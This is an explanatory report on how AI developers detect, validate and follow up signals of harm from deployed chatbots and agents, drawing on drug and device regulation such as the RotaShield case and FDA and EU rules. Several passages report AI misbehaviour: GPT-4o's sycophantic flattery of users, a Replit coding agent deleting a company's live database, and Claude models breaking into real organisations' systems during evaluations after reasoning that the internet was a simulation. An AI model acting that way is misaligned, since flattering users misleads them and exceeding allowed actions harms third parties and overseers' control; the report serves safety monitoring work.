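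Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns strongly against using open-ended groups of conversations to measure how common a harm is. If a question asks what went wrong in each conversation and doesn't allow the answer "nothing", the model will find a fault in every one. The instructions for writing summaries also favour clear descriptions of harm, so ordinary legal guidance may be grouped under "uncredentialed legal advice". Anthropic tested the system's accuracy on the topics of conversations, not on judgements about a model's behaviour or a user's emotions. It recommends using classifiers with fixed categories to measure prevalence, and open-ended groups to understand what those categories contain. This suggests that developers should use the groups to discover a possible harm, then build a classifier to count it.

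### Signals that developers missed

A developer can have the data and still miss a problem. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. It flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

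OpenAI finished releasing a model update on Friday 25 April and realised by Sunday that the model was not behaving as intended, according to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI has not published how many conversations were affected or whether anyone came to harm.

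Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But the automated tests looked good, users in a small trial liked the model, and the release process had no test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the model and later called this the wrong decision.

The trial was badly suited to finding this fault because it measured what users liked, and people often like being agreed with. The update's training had also rewarded answers that earned a thumbs-up, which probably made the problem worse. A small chatbot trial, like a small drug trial, is also weak evidence about rare harms. A developer would need about 200 users with suicidal intent in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that the rate of bad responses to them had doubled from 10% to 20%. If such users make up 0.15% of all users, each group would need about 130,000 users. OpenAI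 has since added sycophancy tests and promised to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the metrics look good.

Anthropic missed a different kind of problem later that year. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) describes three bugs that made Claude's answers worse in August and early September. The first sent requests to servers set up for much longer texts. The second occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the third sometimes discarded the most probable next word. Anthropic published detailed figures on the share of usage affected by the first bug.

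| Requests or users | Share affected |
|---|---|
| Requests to the Sonnet 4 model, from 5 August | 0.8% |
| Requests to Sonnet 4, worst hour on 31 August | 16% |
| Users of the coding tool Claude Code, at least once | about 30% |
| Requests to Sonnet 4 through Amazon's cloud service, at the peak | 0.18% |
| Requests through Google's cloud service | less than 0.0004% |

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish the complaints from normal variation and did not open an investigation until late in the month. One possible reason is that a bug affecting few requests barely changes the total number of complaints. If misdirected requests drew complaints at five times the rate of others, a bug affecting 0.8% of requests would raise total complaints by about 3%, while one affecting 16% would raise them by 64%. Comparing complaints by server type, instead of looking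 only at the total for the whole product, could have revealed a fivefold difference much earlier if there were enough complaints.

Anthropic's tests missed the bugs partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported, which made the faults harder to reproduce. When complaints jumped on 29 August, staff did not immediately connect them with that day's routine change in how traffic was distributed. Anthropic now plans to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve users.

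*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined incidents at Microsoft from June 2020 to February 2024. People, including customers and engineers, reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in other cloud services. Automated monitors raised the rest, and 11.0% of their alarms were false, compared with 6.6% of the reports from people. Almost half of the AI services were still in development or preview, so some of the gap between AI and other services may be due to the products being new rather than to AI itself.

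Most of the serious incidents the researchers examined in detail were slowdowns or failed deployments. Only 14.5% involved invalid output, such as poor answers or faulty content filters, and users often noticed these first. Monitors can detect an unresponsive server much more easily than a fluent but harmful answer. The 38.3% figure may therefore understate how much developers depend on people to find harmful answers. It also covers only incidents that somebody noticed.

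In an October 2026 case reported by Geo News, the non-profit Common Sense Media set up more than a dozen test accounts and found that ChatGPT's version for teenagers often alerted parents late, or not at all, to conversations about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. OpenAI objected that linking a parent's account to a teenager's can take hours and that much of the testing may have ended before the alerts were active. Common Sense Media replied that some accounts had been linked for long enough and that none had produced a timely alert. Testing this few accounts can reveal a fault but is not enough to measure how often it occurs. OpenAI could measure that by taking a random sample of such conversations from linked accounts and publishing the share that led to an alert, and how quickly.

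### What the logs leave out

A developer's records usually end when the user closes the chat, so a user who dies looks the same in the data as one who loses interest. NPR reported on Sophie Rottenberg, who died by suicide in February 2025 after months of confiding in ChatGPT. Her therapist did not know that she was suicidal, and her parents learned of the conversations only months later, when a friend looked through her laptop. The developer had the conversations but no record of her death. Linking logs to health records could supply such missing outcomes, but it requires a separate study.

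Sampling single conversations can also miss a danger that becomes clear only across several. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes short notes that carry safety-related information from one conversation to the next for a limited time. In internal tests, the notes and related training improved safe responses about suicide and self-harm by 39% when the risk was spread over several conversations. Following users over time would catch more of this harm in real traffic but is more intrusive than sampling single conversations.

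A developer's usage data leaves out some traffic entirely. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it privately, so no company has a full record of its use. Clio's published results and the 2026 pilot also exclude business customers, including companies that build their own apps on Claude. If a companion app runs on a developer's model, its conversations may therefore be missing from the developer's published figures, even though its users may be among the most vulnerable. In that case, the app's operator would have to measure harm to those users.

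Privacy limits what developers can examine and publish. Anthropic had a team at Imperial College London try for two weeks to identify users from the pilot's results, and the team could not. But Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) showed in *CLIOPATRA*, using invented medical chats, that protections like Clio's can fail, and they doubt that the Imperial audit rules out such failures. Some newer systems offer mathematical guarantees of privacy instead.

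Outsiders also have no way to check most of these figures. The companies choose the definitions, run the classifiers and decide what to release, and they have a commercial interest in the result. Even in Anthropic's pilot, the company ran the analysis and withheld or edited up to about 3% of the groups in each study, mainly to avoid revealing ways around its safeguards. Developers could make their estimates much easier to judge, without releasing any conversations, by publishing the sample size, the number of flags, how many flagged and unflagged conversations people checked, and how many of each the classifier got wrong. Anyone could then redo the correction and calculate a margin of error, although only an auditor with access to the conversations could confirm the counts.

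## Checking a signal and choosing a follow-up study

An analyst who finds something unusual in public reports or a developer's own logs has to decide whether the danger is real and what to do about it. Practitioners have little guidance on this. Rao, Keller and colleagues collected their concerns for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4), published in March 2026. The team held three workshops in April and May 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies, and reviewed 87 papers. One participant found it unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected". Others asked who could act on a finding and called for thresholds that would prompt a review. The report does not measure how many organisations have the problem.

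Drug regulators do have written procedures for this stage, and much of their method also works for software.

### Validating a signal step by step

Suppose the signal is the 30 self-harm reports about Chatbot A from the earlier invented example, and the developer suspects a recent update. The analyst starts by reading every report and tracing it to the most detailed source available. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, had AI models do this for 253 public records of incidents involving AI agents, which act through tools such as a browser or command line. The check confirmed 168 records and corrected 76, usually by changing a number, a date or a model's name. Two records contradicted their sources, and seven remained unconfirmed. According to one headline, an AI agent had deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster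 investigated and attributed the deletion to human error.

Reading Chatbot A's 30 reports shows that two concern another product and five more are duplicates, which leaves 23. The developer can find the logs for only 15 of the 23, and 12 of those involved the updated version. The eight reports without logs are not evidence against the signal, since nobody knows which version they involved.

The analyst next checks timing. In two of the 12 cases, the self-harm began before the user had the update, so the update can't have started it. The analyst then looks for other explanations in the remaining ten cases and finds a plausible one, such as a recent bereavement, in four. This leaves six cases that support the signal well and four that remain possible.

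The European Medicines Agency recommends a similar count, first of all cases after removing duplicates and then of those with supporting evidence, such as compatible timing or no obvious alternative cause. It also recommends checking whether the cases resemble one another and whether larger doses make the reaction more likely. For a chatbot, hours of use could stand in for dose. If the analyst then recalculates the proportional reporting ratio, the other chatbots' reports need the same cleaning, or the comparison will be biased against them.

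For an AI agent, the other explanations often involve its surroundings. Wang and colleagues examined 72 incidents with real-world harm, and 62 involved no attacker. In those 62, the agent did what its task required but missed an ordinary hazard, such as a test database that was also the live one. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) links each possible cause to the information needed to test it. For instance, an investigator checking whether a web page had misled an agent would need the text of that page as well as the agent's actions.

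### Reproducing the behaviour

The last step of validation is to try to reproduce the failure. Testers need the same model version, the same settings and standing instructions, and the conversation that led up to the failure. They also need many runs and something to compare them with. If the updated chatbot gives a dangerous answer in 8 of 100 runs and the previous version in 1 of 100, chance alone would make the updated version look at least this much worse less than 2% of the time.

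Wang and colleagues built such comparisons for 96 agent incidents. In one, from July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a company's live database. The reported cause was that testing and the live site shared a database. The researchers rebuilt this situation offline, along with a control in which the tests used a temporary database. Current models wiped the live data in about half of the runs with the shared database and in none of the 15 control runs. Across all the replications, five models repeated the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of runs, compared with at most 1% when the reported cause was removed. This is good evidence that the reported causes can produce the harm, but without the companies' logs, it can't establish that they did so in the original incidents.

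Failing to reproduce a problem is much weaker evidence than reproducing it. With no harm in 15 runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 20%, and with none in 30 runs, about 11%. The test conditions may also differ from real use in a way nobody has noticed. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, describes a bug that made its coding tool forgetful. Staff could not reproduce it at first, partly because an unrelated display change hid it in most sessions. During the company's 2025 faults, the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic never reproduced one of those bugs on its Sonnet 4 model but rolled back the change there as a precaution.

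### Stopping and restarting the suspected cause

Reproducing a fault is one part of establishing causation. AI incident monitoring mostly leaves causation out. Marko Grobelnik, a Slovenian AI expert, told a summit in New Delhi that "we don't have any notion of causality" (Business Standard, 2026). Drug safety has a common scale for judging causation in individual cases, developed by the World Health Organization and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre (UMC). The criteria below come from UMC's guide to the scale, and the AI examples are invented.

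| Category | Criteria for a drug | Comparable AI case |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | Plausible timing; no other explanation; a plausible response to stopping the drug; a specific, recognised reaction; if necessary, a return on restarting | A distinctive fault stops after a rollback and returns when testers restore the version |
| Probable | Reasonable timing; other causes unlikely; a reasonable response to stopping | The fault stops after a rollback, and nobody restores the version |
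| Possible | Reasonable timing, but another cause could explain the event | The fault follows an update, but the user changed the settings that day |
| Unlikely | Improbable timing; other causes plausible | The harm began before the update |
| Conditional | More data needed or under examination | The developer is still retrieving the logs |
| Unassessable | Insufficient or contradictory information that nobody can complete | The developer no longer has the logs, and the reporter is anonymous |

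According to UMC, the scale reduces disagreement between assessors but can't prove a connection or measure how likely one is. Most cases end up as "possible" or "probable", in part because giving a patient a suspect drug again is rarely ethical. AI developers, by contrast, can restore a suspect version in a closed test environment and switch between versions as often as they like.

A rollback is hard to interpret when it reverses several changes at once. The April 2025 update that made ChatGPT sycophantic combined changes that had each looked beneficial alone, and OpenAI thinks they may have caused the problem together. The improvement after the rollback suggests that the update caused the problem, but it doesn't show which changes were responsible.

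A rollback can also remove a real fault and still seem to fail if another fault remains. Anthropic's coding tool had three separate problems in spring 2026. The company reduced the model's default reasoning effort on 4 March and reversed this on 7 April. The forgetfulness bug lasted from 26 March to 10 April. From 16 to 20 April, an instruction to keep answers short reduced coding quality. A user affected by the first two problems would still have seen poor results on 8 April, although the first cause was gone.

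Investigators can separate such causes by removing one component at a time. Anthropic deleted lines from the instructions, measured the effect of each, and found a 3% drop on one of its tests. xAI used the same technique in July 2025 after its chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages. The company traced the behaviour to three instructions, including one not to fear offending "politically correct" people, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

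These experiments show that a version or an instruction produces bad answers, but no rollback can show whether a bad answer then led someone to self-harm. To investigate that in a single case, an investigator needs the person's history. Estimating the effect in general requires a study of many people. For groups of cases, UMC's *Clinical assessment* recommends the criteria that the statistician Austin Bradford Hill set out in 1965, which include the strength, consistency and timing of an association.

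### Which signals to handle first

A developer may have dozens of signals and only a few people to investigate them. The European Medicines Agency ranks signals by criteria that also suit AI, including how severe, reversible and preventable the harm is and how many people are exposed. It gives extra weight to vulnerable groups and considers whether similar products may share the problem. Whether the risk is new also matters, because a known risk may already have a warning or safeguard.

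One signal might concern failed alerts to parents about a teenager's suicidal messages, and another might concern wrong advice on tax deadlines. The tax advice may affect a thousand times as many people, but most of them can recover their money, so the alerts should come first, especially if the developer can repair them within days. Among equally severe signals, those with a simple fix should come before those that need months of research, because fixing them quickly prevents more harm.

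Priorities can change as evidence arrives. If the tax advice turned out to come from a model that many companies use, it would have spread much further than the first reports suggested.

### When one case is enough

A signal usually rests on several reports, but a single case can be convincing if the event is specific and has few other explanations. UMC's example is anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, after penicillin. Similarly, if a log shows that an agent issued the command that erased a company's records, investigators can tell which system did it without a statistical test.

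Statistics are still needed to estimate how often the harm will happen. One event in a million sessions is compatible with a true rate from about 1 in 40 million to 1 in 180,000. If the harm is grave, an organisation need not narrow that range before acting. Under European medicines rules, a company must notify regulators of an "emerging safety issue" within three working days of recognising it, and a single case can be enough evidence of one. Regulators may also restrict a medicine before they finish assessing the signal.

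Unlike a deleted database, suicide also occurs without chatbots, so one death after months of conversations does not establish that the chatbot caused it. But if the transcript contains instructions for suicide, the developer has found a dangerous failure and has enough reason to block such answers, whether or not the failure contributed to the death.

A serious case is also a reason to search for others. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during tests. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set from runs with internet access, in which Anthropic later found a fourth incident. The company then scanned 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no further incidents of similar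 severity.

In July Anthropic at first attributed the attacks mainly to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation. Investigators later reran the models from points in the transcripts after editing the evidence about whether the systems were real. Claude Mythos 5 continued even when the edits made this clearer, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In September the company instead concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. Cutting off internet access would have been the right immediate response under either explanation, but only the later one meant that the models also needed attention.

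### Choosing a follow-up study

Validation may leave the cause or the size of the risk uncertain. The best follow-up study depends on which matters more for the decision.

| Design | What it compares | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit of sampled logs | Responses with a written standard | How often the system responds badly | Usually lacks the outcome for the user |
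| Case-control study | Past AI use by people with and without the harm | Whether a rare harm is linked to use | Users may differ in other ways |
| Users compared with themselves | Periods of use and non-use in the same person | Whether harm is more common during use | A growing crisis may itself increase use |
| Staged or randomised rollout | People with and without a change | Whether the change causes a difference, if assignment is random | Rare harms require huge groups |
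| User survey | Answers across groups or dates | Experiences missing from the logs | People who answer may be unusual |

**An audit** is often the quickest option for a developer. If reviewers find no harmful response in a random sample of *n* conversations, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is about 3 ÷ n, a result known as the rule of three. At that rate, the chance of finding nothing would be only 5%:

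(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

For 30,000 conversations, the limit is 1 in 10,000. In a product with 40 million conversations a year, there could still be up to 4,000 harmful responses a year. The rule also assumes that reviewers notice every harmful response. If they notice only 60%, the limit rises to 1 in 6,000.

**A case-control study** starts with people who have already come to harm, which makes it efficient for rare outcomes. Suppose 60 of 200 patients treated for self-harm had used a companion app in the previous month, compared with 120 of 800 similar patients treated for something else. The odds ratio is (60 × 680) ÷ (140 × 120) = 2.4, with a 95% interval of 1.7 to 3.5. Loneliness could explain this association if it leads people both to use the app and to harm themselves.

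**Comparing users with themselves** removes the effect of lasting differences between people. Suppose 100 people each used the app for three months of a year and had one crisis that year. If use and crises were unrelated, about 25 crises would fall in the months of use. If 40 did, the monthly rate was twice as high during use: (40 ÷ 3) ÷ (60 ÷ 9) = 2. But people may turn to the app because they are already getting worse. A rise in crises just before use began would point to this explanation.

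**A randomised rollout** deals with both problems because chance decides who gets a change. Nobody should randomly assign people to a version suspected of serious harm, but a developer that can't deliver a fix to everyone at once can randomise who gets it first. The main obstacle is the number of users needed. If a harm affects one user in 100,000 each month, an 80% chance of detecting a doubling within a month requires about 2.3 million users in each group. A staged rollout without randomisation is easier, but the first country or volunteers to get the change may differ from everyone else.

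Surveys can reach people who were harmed outside the chat. A participant in the NIST workshops warned that people tend to ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy. If 500 of 10,000 users respond and 100 of them report harm, the share of all 10,000 who were harmed could be anywhere from 1% to 96%, even if every answer is true.

An audit and a trial of similar tools can leave quite different impressions. Sebin and Sebin describe an example from Kenya. In the audit, which covered 16 clinics, reviewers found actively harmful language-model recommendations in 115 of 1,469 patient encounters (7.8%), and 67 of these recommendations ended up in the final records. A later trial with 9,691 patients, randomised in groups, found no significant difference in treatment failure after 14 days and no serious adverse events attributed to the tool. Clinicians may have caught many of the errors, and good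 advice may have offset others. The audit alone could not have shown whether patients did worse, and the trial doesn't rule out rare injuries.

### Writing triggers in advance

Sebin and Sebin propose a table for hospitals that lists an indicator, someone responsible, an escalation criterion and a response for each control point. They leave the thresholds to local judgement and describe the controls as safeguards to test, not a proven standard. The next table is an example for a chatbot developer, and all its numbers are invented.

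| Trigger | Action and deadline | Decision-maker |
|---|---|---|
| One credible report of a death or life-threatening injury linked to the system's output | Preserve logs and version the same day; decide on a temporary restriction within 24 hours | Head of safety |
| Three separate reports of the same serious harm within 30 days, or a statistical alarm | Complete validation within 5 working days | Lead safety analyst |
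| Testers reproduce a serious fault at least twice as often as in the previous version, and chance is an unlikely explanation | Roll back or block the behaviour within 24 hours | Head of safety |
| A monthly audit of 30,000 conversations finds at least three severely harmful responses | Audit 300,000 more within 10 working days | Head of monitoring |
| Cause or rate still unknown 30 days after validation | Choose a follow-up study and start it within 30 days | Chair of the safety committee |

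Each role needs a named person and a deputy. The decision-maker should be able to restrict the product without the product team's consent. If the deadline passes without a decision, a restriction could begin automatically. A written trigger could have required OpenAI to investigate its expert testers' doubts about the sycophantic update before releasing it.

The audit threshold shows why the numbers need testing. If the true rate of severely harmful responses is 1 in 100,000, an audit of 30,000 conversations will reach the threshold of three only about 0.4% of the time, so false alarms will be rare. But if the rate is ten times higher, the audit will still find fewer than three 42% of the time. A threshold of two would miss fewer real problems but produce more false alarms.

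### False alarms and delay

A developer can compare the harm from acting too soon with the harm from waiting. It is better to act before the investigation ends if:

probability that the signal is real × harm from waiting > harm from acting

Suppose a feature may be causing five serious injuries a week and an investigation will take two weeks. If the signal is real, leaving the feature on during the investigation will lead to ten injuries. Switching it off for those two weeks might cause, say, two injuries among people who relied on it. Switching it off before investigating is then better if the probability that the signal is real exceeds 20%, even though as many as four in five such decisions could prove unnecessary. If an earlier version can do nearly the same job and switching to it would cause only 0.2 injuries, the threshold falls to 2%.

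Acting on a signal can cause harm that is easy to overlook. Balendran and colleagues warn that hospitals may disable a faulty AI system without trying to correct it, which disrupts the clinical work built around it. Frequent alarms also use up reviewers' time. The European Medicines Agency tells companies to reserve urgent notifications for urgent problems to avoid saturating the system.

Delay is most likely when a fault resembles ordinary variation. Grok's replies were public, and xAI disabled the bot 16 hours after the faulty update. OpenAI finished rolling back ChatGPT's sycophantic update about five days after its release began. Anthropic removed the last of the harmful changes to Claude Code 47 days after introducing the first. It now plans to gradually release changes that might reduce quality and to observe them for longer. Gradual release limits how many people a fault can reach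 before anyone notices it.

Formal studies add further delays. Another participant in the NIST workshops described waiting months for approval of studies that were exempt from the usual rules on human-subjects research. A developer can avoid much of that wait by preparing a study plan and getting it approved before a signal appears.

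## Rules that trigger follow-up studies for medicines, medical devices and vehicles

Regulators can legally require follow-up on medicines, medical devices and vehicles, but an AI developer would have to plan similar follow-up itself. The RotaShield vaccine shows what this follow-up involves, because the reports, doses, background rate and later studies are all on record.

### RotaShield, 1998–1999

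The RotaShield vaccine protected infants against rotavirus, a common cause of severe diarrhoea. The US licensed it on 31 August 1998, although its trials had already raised a suspicion that it could cause intussusception, a blockage that occurs when one part of the bowel folds into another. Five of 10,054 vaccinated infants had developed the condition, compared with one of 4,633 in the control groups. If the vaccine had no effect on the risk, at least five of six cases would occur in the vaccinated group about 39% of the time. But three of the five vaccinated infants had fallen ill about a week after a dose, so the package insert listed intussusception as a possible reaction, and a federal advisory committee asked for monitoring.

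By 7 July 1999, the national reporting system for vaccines (VAERS) had received 15 reports of intussusception after RotaShield, according to CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine*, from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The manufacturer, Wyeth, estimated that doctors had given 1.5 million doses by 1 June. New York hospital records from before the vaccine's launch supplied a background rate of 51 cases per 100,000 infants a year. These figures give the number of cases to expect by coincidence in the week after a dose:

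1.5 million doses × 1 week = about 28,800 infant-years

28,800 × 51 ÷ 100,000 = about 15 expected cases

The CDC expected 14 to 16 coincidental cases of illness within a week of a dose. VAERS had only 11 such reports among infants vaccinated before 1 June, so a rule that required more reports than expected would have missed the signal.

The CDC did not dismiss the reports, partly because doctors and parents report only some of the cases they see. If fewer than about three-quarters of cases reached VAERS, the true number was above the expected 15. The timing was also suspicious. Across all 15 reports, 12 infants fell ill within a week of vaccination, 11 of them on days three to five. People may be more likely to report an illness that soon follows a vaccination, but that would not explain why there were no cases in the first two days. If the 12 cases had been equally likely to fall on any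 of the seven days, the chance of at least 11 falling within some three-day stretch would have been at most about 0.3%.

Two small studies also suggested a higher rate after vaccination. At Kaiser Permanente in Northern California, the rate in the week after a dose was 5.7 times the rate in unvaccinated infants, but this estimate was based on a single case, and its 95% interval ran from 0.7 to 50. Minnesota had three cases within a week of a dose, compared with about 0.5 expected from New York's background rate. The probability of three or more cases occurring by chance was about 1.6%. The CDC considered none of the three sources conclusive but was concerned that they agreed. In July it recommended postponing the vaccine until November, and Wyeth stopped distributing it. The delay carried little risk because the next rotavirus season was still four to six months away in most of the country,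 and more data would arrive before then.

The main follow-up study was already under way, having begun on 27 May, when VAERS had only nine reports. *Intussusception among infants given an oral rotavirus vaccine* (Murphy, Gargiullo and colleagues, 2001) compared 429 infants who had intussusception with 1,763 healthy infants of the same age, born at the same hospitals, in 19 states. Of the sick infants, 17.2% had received the vaccine, compared with 12.8% of the healthy ones, an unadjusted odds ratio of 1.4. But for the 3 to 14 days after a first dose, the adjusted odds ratio was 21.7 (95% interval 9.6 to 48.9). A study that recorded only whether infants had ever received the vaccine, and not when, would have missed most of the effect.

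Murphy and colleagues estimated that a full national programme would cause one extra case for every 4,670 to 9,474 infants vaccinated. *Population-based study of rotavirus vaccination and intussusception*, which used the records of several health plans, estimated one in 11,073. CDC's *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception* gives the rate as one or two per 10,000. At that rate, the 10,054 vaccinated infants in the original trials would have had only one or two extra cases, too few to stand out. The 1.5 million doses went to at least 500,000 infants, since each could receive up to three. Using Murphy and colleagues' range, the vaccine had probably caused between 50 and 320 cases by the time VAERS had 15 reports.

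Wyeth withdrew RotaShield on 15 October 1999. A week later the advisory committee concluded that the vaccine increased the risk of intussusception and withdrew its recommendation, as CDC's *Withdrawal of Rotavirus Vaccine Recommendation* records. The choice was not obvious, because rotavirus sent more than 50,000 American children to hospital each year, about one for every 80 births, and the vaccine had prevented almost all such admissions in trials. It would have prevented roughly 60 to 120 hospital stays for each case of intussusception it caused. The committee warned that its decision might not suit countries where rotavirus did more harm. The disease then killed an estimated 600,000 young children a year worldwide.

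### Studies the FDA can require for medicines

In the RotaShield case, public agencies organised the main investigation and the manufacturer stopped distribution voluntarily. In 2007 Congress gave the FDA the power to make companies carry out safety studies of medicines already on the market. The power is in section 505(o)(3) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. FDA's *Postmarketing Studies and Clinical Trials* (2019), a draft guidance document, lists the three permitted purposes:

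- to assess a known serious risk
- to assess signals of a serious risk
- to identify an unexpected serious risk when the available data indicate the potential for one

The FDA can require a study when it approves a drug. To require one later, it must have "new safety information". The definition in the U.S. Code (2011) covers information from a clinical trial, an adverse event report, an earlier post-approval study, the scientific literature or the FDA's own surveillance system. The law sets no minimum number of reports or statistical threshold, so one persuasive report could be enough.

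The FDA must also show that less demanding methods will not answer the question. It can require a study only after finding that adverse event reports and its active surveillance system, which analyses electronic health data, are insufficient. To require a clinical trial, it must also find that a study without assigned treatment is insufficient. The FDA can sometimes skip the early steps. For example, it can go straight to animal studies to investigate whether a drug causes cancer, because side-effect reports are unlikely to establish this. For RotaShield, the agency could have argued that a study was needed because the reports were too incomplete and the existing health-plan data too sparse. It would have had no grounds to require a trial, because comparing sick and healthy infants was enough.

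The FDA specifies the population to study, and the company has to supply a timetable and report on progress every year. A company that misses a deadline breaks the law unless it can show good cause. The power doesn't cover generic drugs or most medicines sold without a prescription.

Reports that arrive after approval trigger only a minority of these studies. *A descriptive analysis of postmarketing requirement studies and clinical trials* (Choi, Etchey and colleagues, 2024) examined the 1,079 requirements that the FDA imposed under this power from 2013 to 2019. The agency imposed 73% of them at approval and 27% (about 41 a year) afterwards. Of the 339 that companies had fulfilled, 180 (53%) led to a change in the drug's label. The studies therefore often produce something a regulator can use, but the 53% does not measure how many suspicions were correct, because a label can also change when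 a study clarifies or rules out a risk.

### How often drug companies finish on time

Among the completed studies that Choi and colleagues examined, the median time from the FDA's requirement to the results was 483 days overall and 690 days for clinical trials. The typical wait is longer, because these medians exclude the 59% of requirements that were still open.

According to FDA's *Report on the Performance of Drugs and Biologics Firms in Conducting Postmarketing Requirements and Commitments*, 218 of the 885 open requirements under section 505(o)(3) (25%) were behind their original schedule in September 2024. The figure was 30% for required drug studies of every kind, including those on children. *FDA finds most postmarketing requirements, commitments progressing on schedule* (Eglovitch, 2026) describes the other 70% as submitted on time, but FDA's "on schedule" category also includes studies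 that have not started and are not yet due to start. Such studies made up about half of the on-schedule section 505(o)(3) requirements (334 of 667).

A group of requirements from the same year gives a better idea of what eventually happens. The FDA established 316 in fiscal year 2018, and this is where they stood six to seven years later:

| Status in September 2024 | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
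| Fulfilled | 112 | 35% |
| Released by the FDA without being fulfilled | 64 | 20% |
| Final report submitted | 19 | 6% |
| Under way and on schedule | 33 | 10% |
| Not started, but not yet due | 13 | 4% |
| Delayed | 75 | 24% |

More than half of the 140 required studies still open were late. Some delays have ordinary causes, such as difficulty recruiting patients for a trial of a drug they can already get from a pharmacy. The FDA releases a company from a required study when the study is no longer feasible or useful, when the drug has left the market, or when a revised requirement replaces the old one. The question a required study is meant to answer often stays open for years while patients keep taking the drug.

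### Section 522 orders for medical devices

The power for devices works differently. Section 522 of the same Act, which appears in the U.S. Code's *Postmarket surveillance* section, lets the FDA order a manufacturer to monitor a device in the FDA's two higher risk classes if at least one of these conditions applies:

- a failure would be reasonably likely to have serious health consequences
- the FDA expects significant use in children
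- the device stays in the body for more than a year, or sustains life outside a hospital or similar facility

The conditions concern what a device is and who uses it. None requires a signal, so the FDA can order surveillance before anything has gone wrong. Section 522 also does not require the agency to find existing reports insufficient, although it must do so for drugs.

The manufacturer has 30 days to submit a plan, and the FDA has 60 days to review it. Surveillance must begin within 15 months of the order and can normally last up to 36 months, although the FDA can require longer for devices used in children. A manufacturer that takes the full time allowed would finish more than four years after the order. The manufacturer can also dispute the order. During the FDA's review of the dispute, the device is not treated as breaking the law because of the disputed order, unless public health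 requires it.

It is hard to tell how well manufacturers comply. According to MedTech Dive, the FDA and outside reviewers found that many do. JD Supra's *Unpacking Averages*, a lawyer's analysis, tried to count completed studies in the FDA's public database, but a large share had the status "other", apparently because the agency was replacing its old labels.

### European safety studies and trend reports

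In the EU, Article 10a of Regulation 726/2004 allows the European Medicines Agency to impose a post-authorisation safety study if there are concerns about a medicine's risks. This is a lower bar than in the US, where the regulator must first find that reports and health records are insufficient. The company has 30 days to request an opportunity to respond in writing. The European Commission then withdraws or confirms the obligation, taking the agency's opinion into account, and a confirmed obligation becomes a condition of the medicine's authorisation. The EU's drug safety committee must approve the study plan before work starts, and the company must submit its final report within 12 months of the end of data collection.

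For devices, the EU relies more on the manufacturer's own monitoring. *Will the EU Medical Device Regulation help to improve the safety and performance...* (Niemiec, 2022) explains that every manufacturer must actively collect data on a device's safety and performance throughout the device's life, under a plan included in the manufacturer's application. Most AI devices will probably fall into the two middle risk classes, IIa and IIb, so a private certification company will check them before sale.

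The trigger in Article 88 of that regulation is unusual because it is explicitly statistical. A manufacturer must report a statistically significant increase in the frequency or severity of non-serious incidents or expected side effects if the increase could significantly affect the balance of benefits and risks and may create an unacceptable danger. The authorities can then assess the trend themselves and require the manufacturer to act. Serious incidents have their own rules and deadlines.

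The regulation doesn't define "statistically significant". The manufacturer has to state in its plan how often it expects such incidents, how long it will observe them and which statistical method it will use. For example, a manufacturer might expect an AI scanner to produce two harmless false alarms per 1,000 scans, or 20 in a month with 10,000 scans. If it treats a count as significant when chance would produce one at least that high less than 5% of the time, 29 false alarms trigger a report. If it chooses 0.1%, it takes 36. Both choices would look reasonable in a plan, but under the second, the manufacturer wouldn't have to report 35 false alarms, a 75% increase.

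With heavy use, by contrast, even trivial increases can be statistically significant. At a million scans a month, the manufacturer would expect 2,000 false alarms, and an increase of less than 4% would be significant at the 5% level. The second part of the test, on benefits and risks, is meant to filter out such increases, but it also gives the manufacturer another judgement that it can make in its own favour.

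### AI-enabled devices under these rules

Section 522 orders can apply to algorithms as well as implants, and at least two concern software that makes medical decisions automatically. The FDA's list of these orders includes one from 4 March 2024 for the iLet dosing decision software, which calculates insulin doses for people with diabetes, and gives the status of that study as delayed. Another, from 1 May 2025, covers DEKA Loop, also an automated insulin-dosing product, and its study is under way. Software can adjust doses automatically without machine learning, so whether either product counts as AI depends on the definition.

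TruDi, the sinus navigation system, could plausibly qualify as well, since a wrong position on the screen might lead a surgeon to damage an artery. The FDA would not first have to prove that the AI had injured anyone. A surveillance plan could require the manufacturer to count operations, the denominator missing from the public reports.

The rules for individual reports are harder to apply to faults specific to AI. Manufacturers normally have 30 days to send the FDA a required report, or five days if urgent action is needed to prevent substantial harm. Babic and colleagues argue that the usual idea of a malfunction does not cover a system that performs worse because its patients have changed, or one that works well on average but badly for a particular group. In these cases nothing breaks on a particular day, so there may be no event from which to count the deadline.

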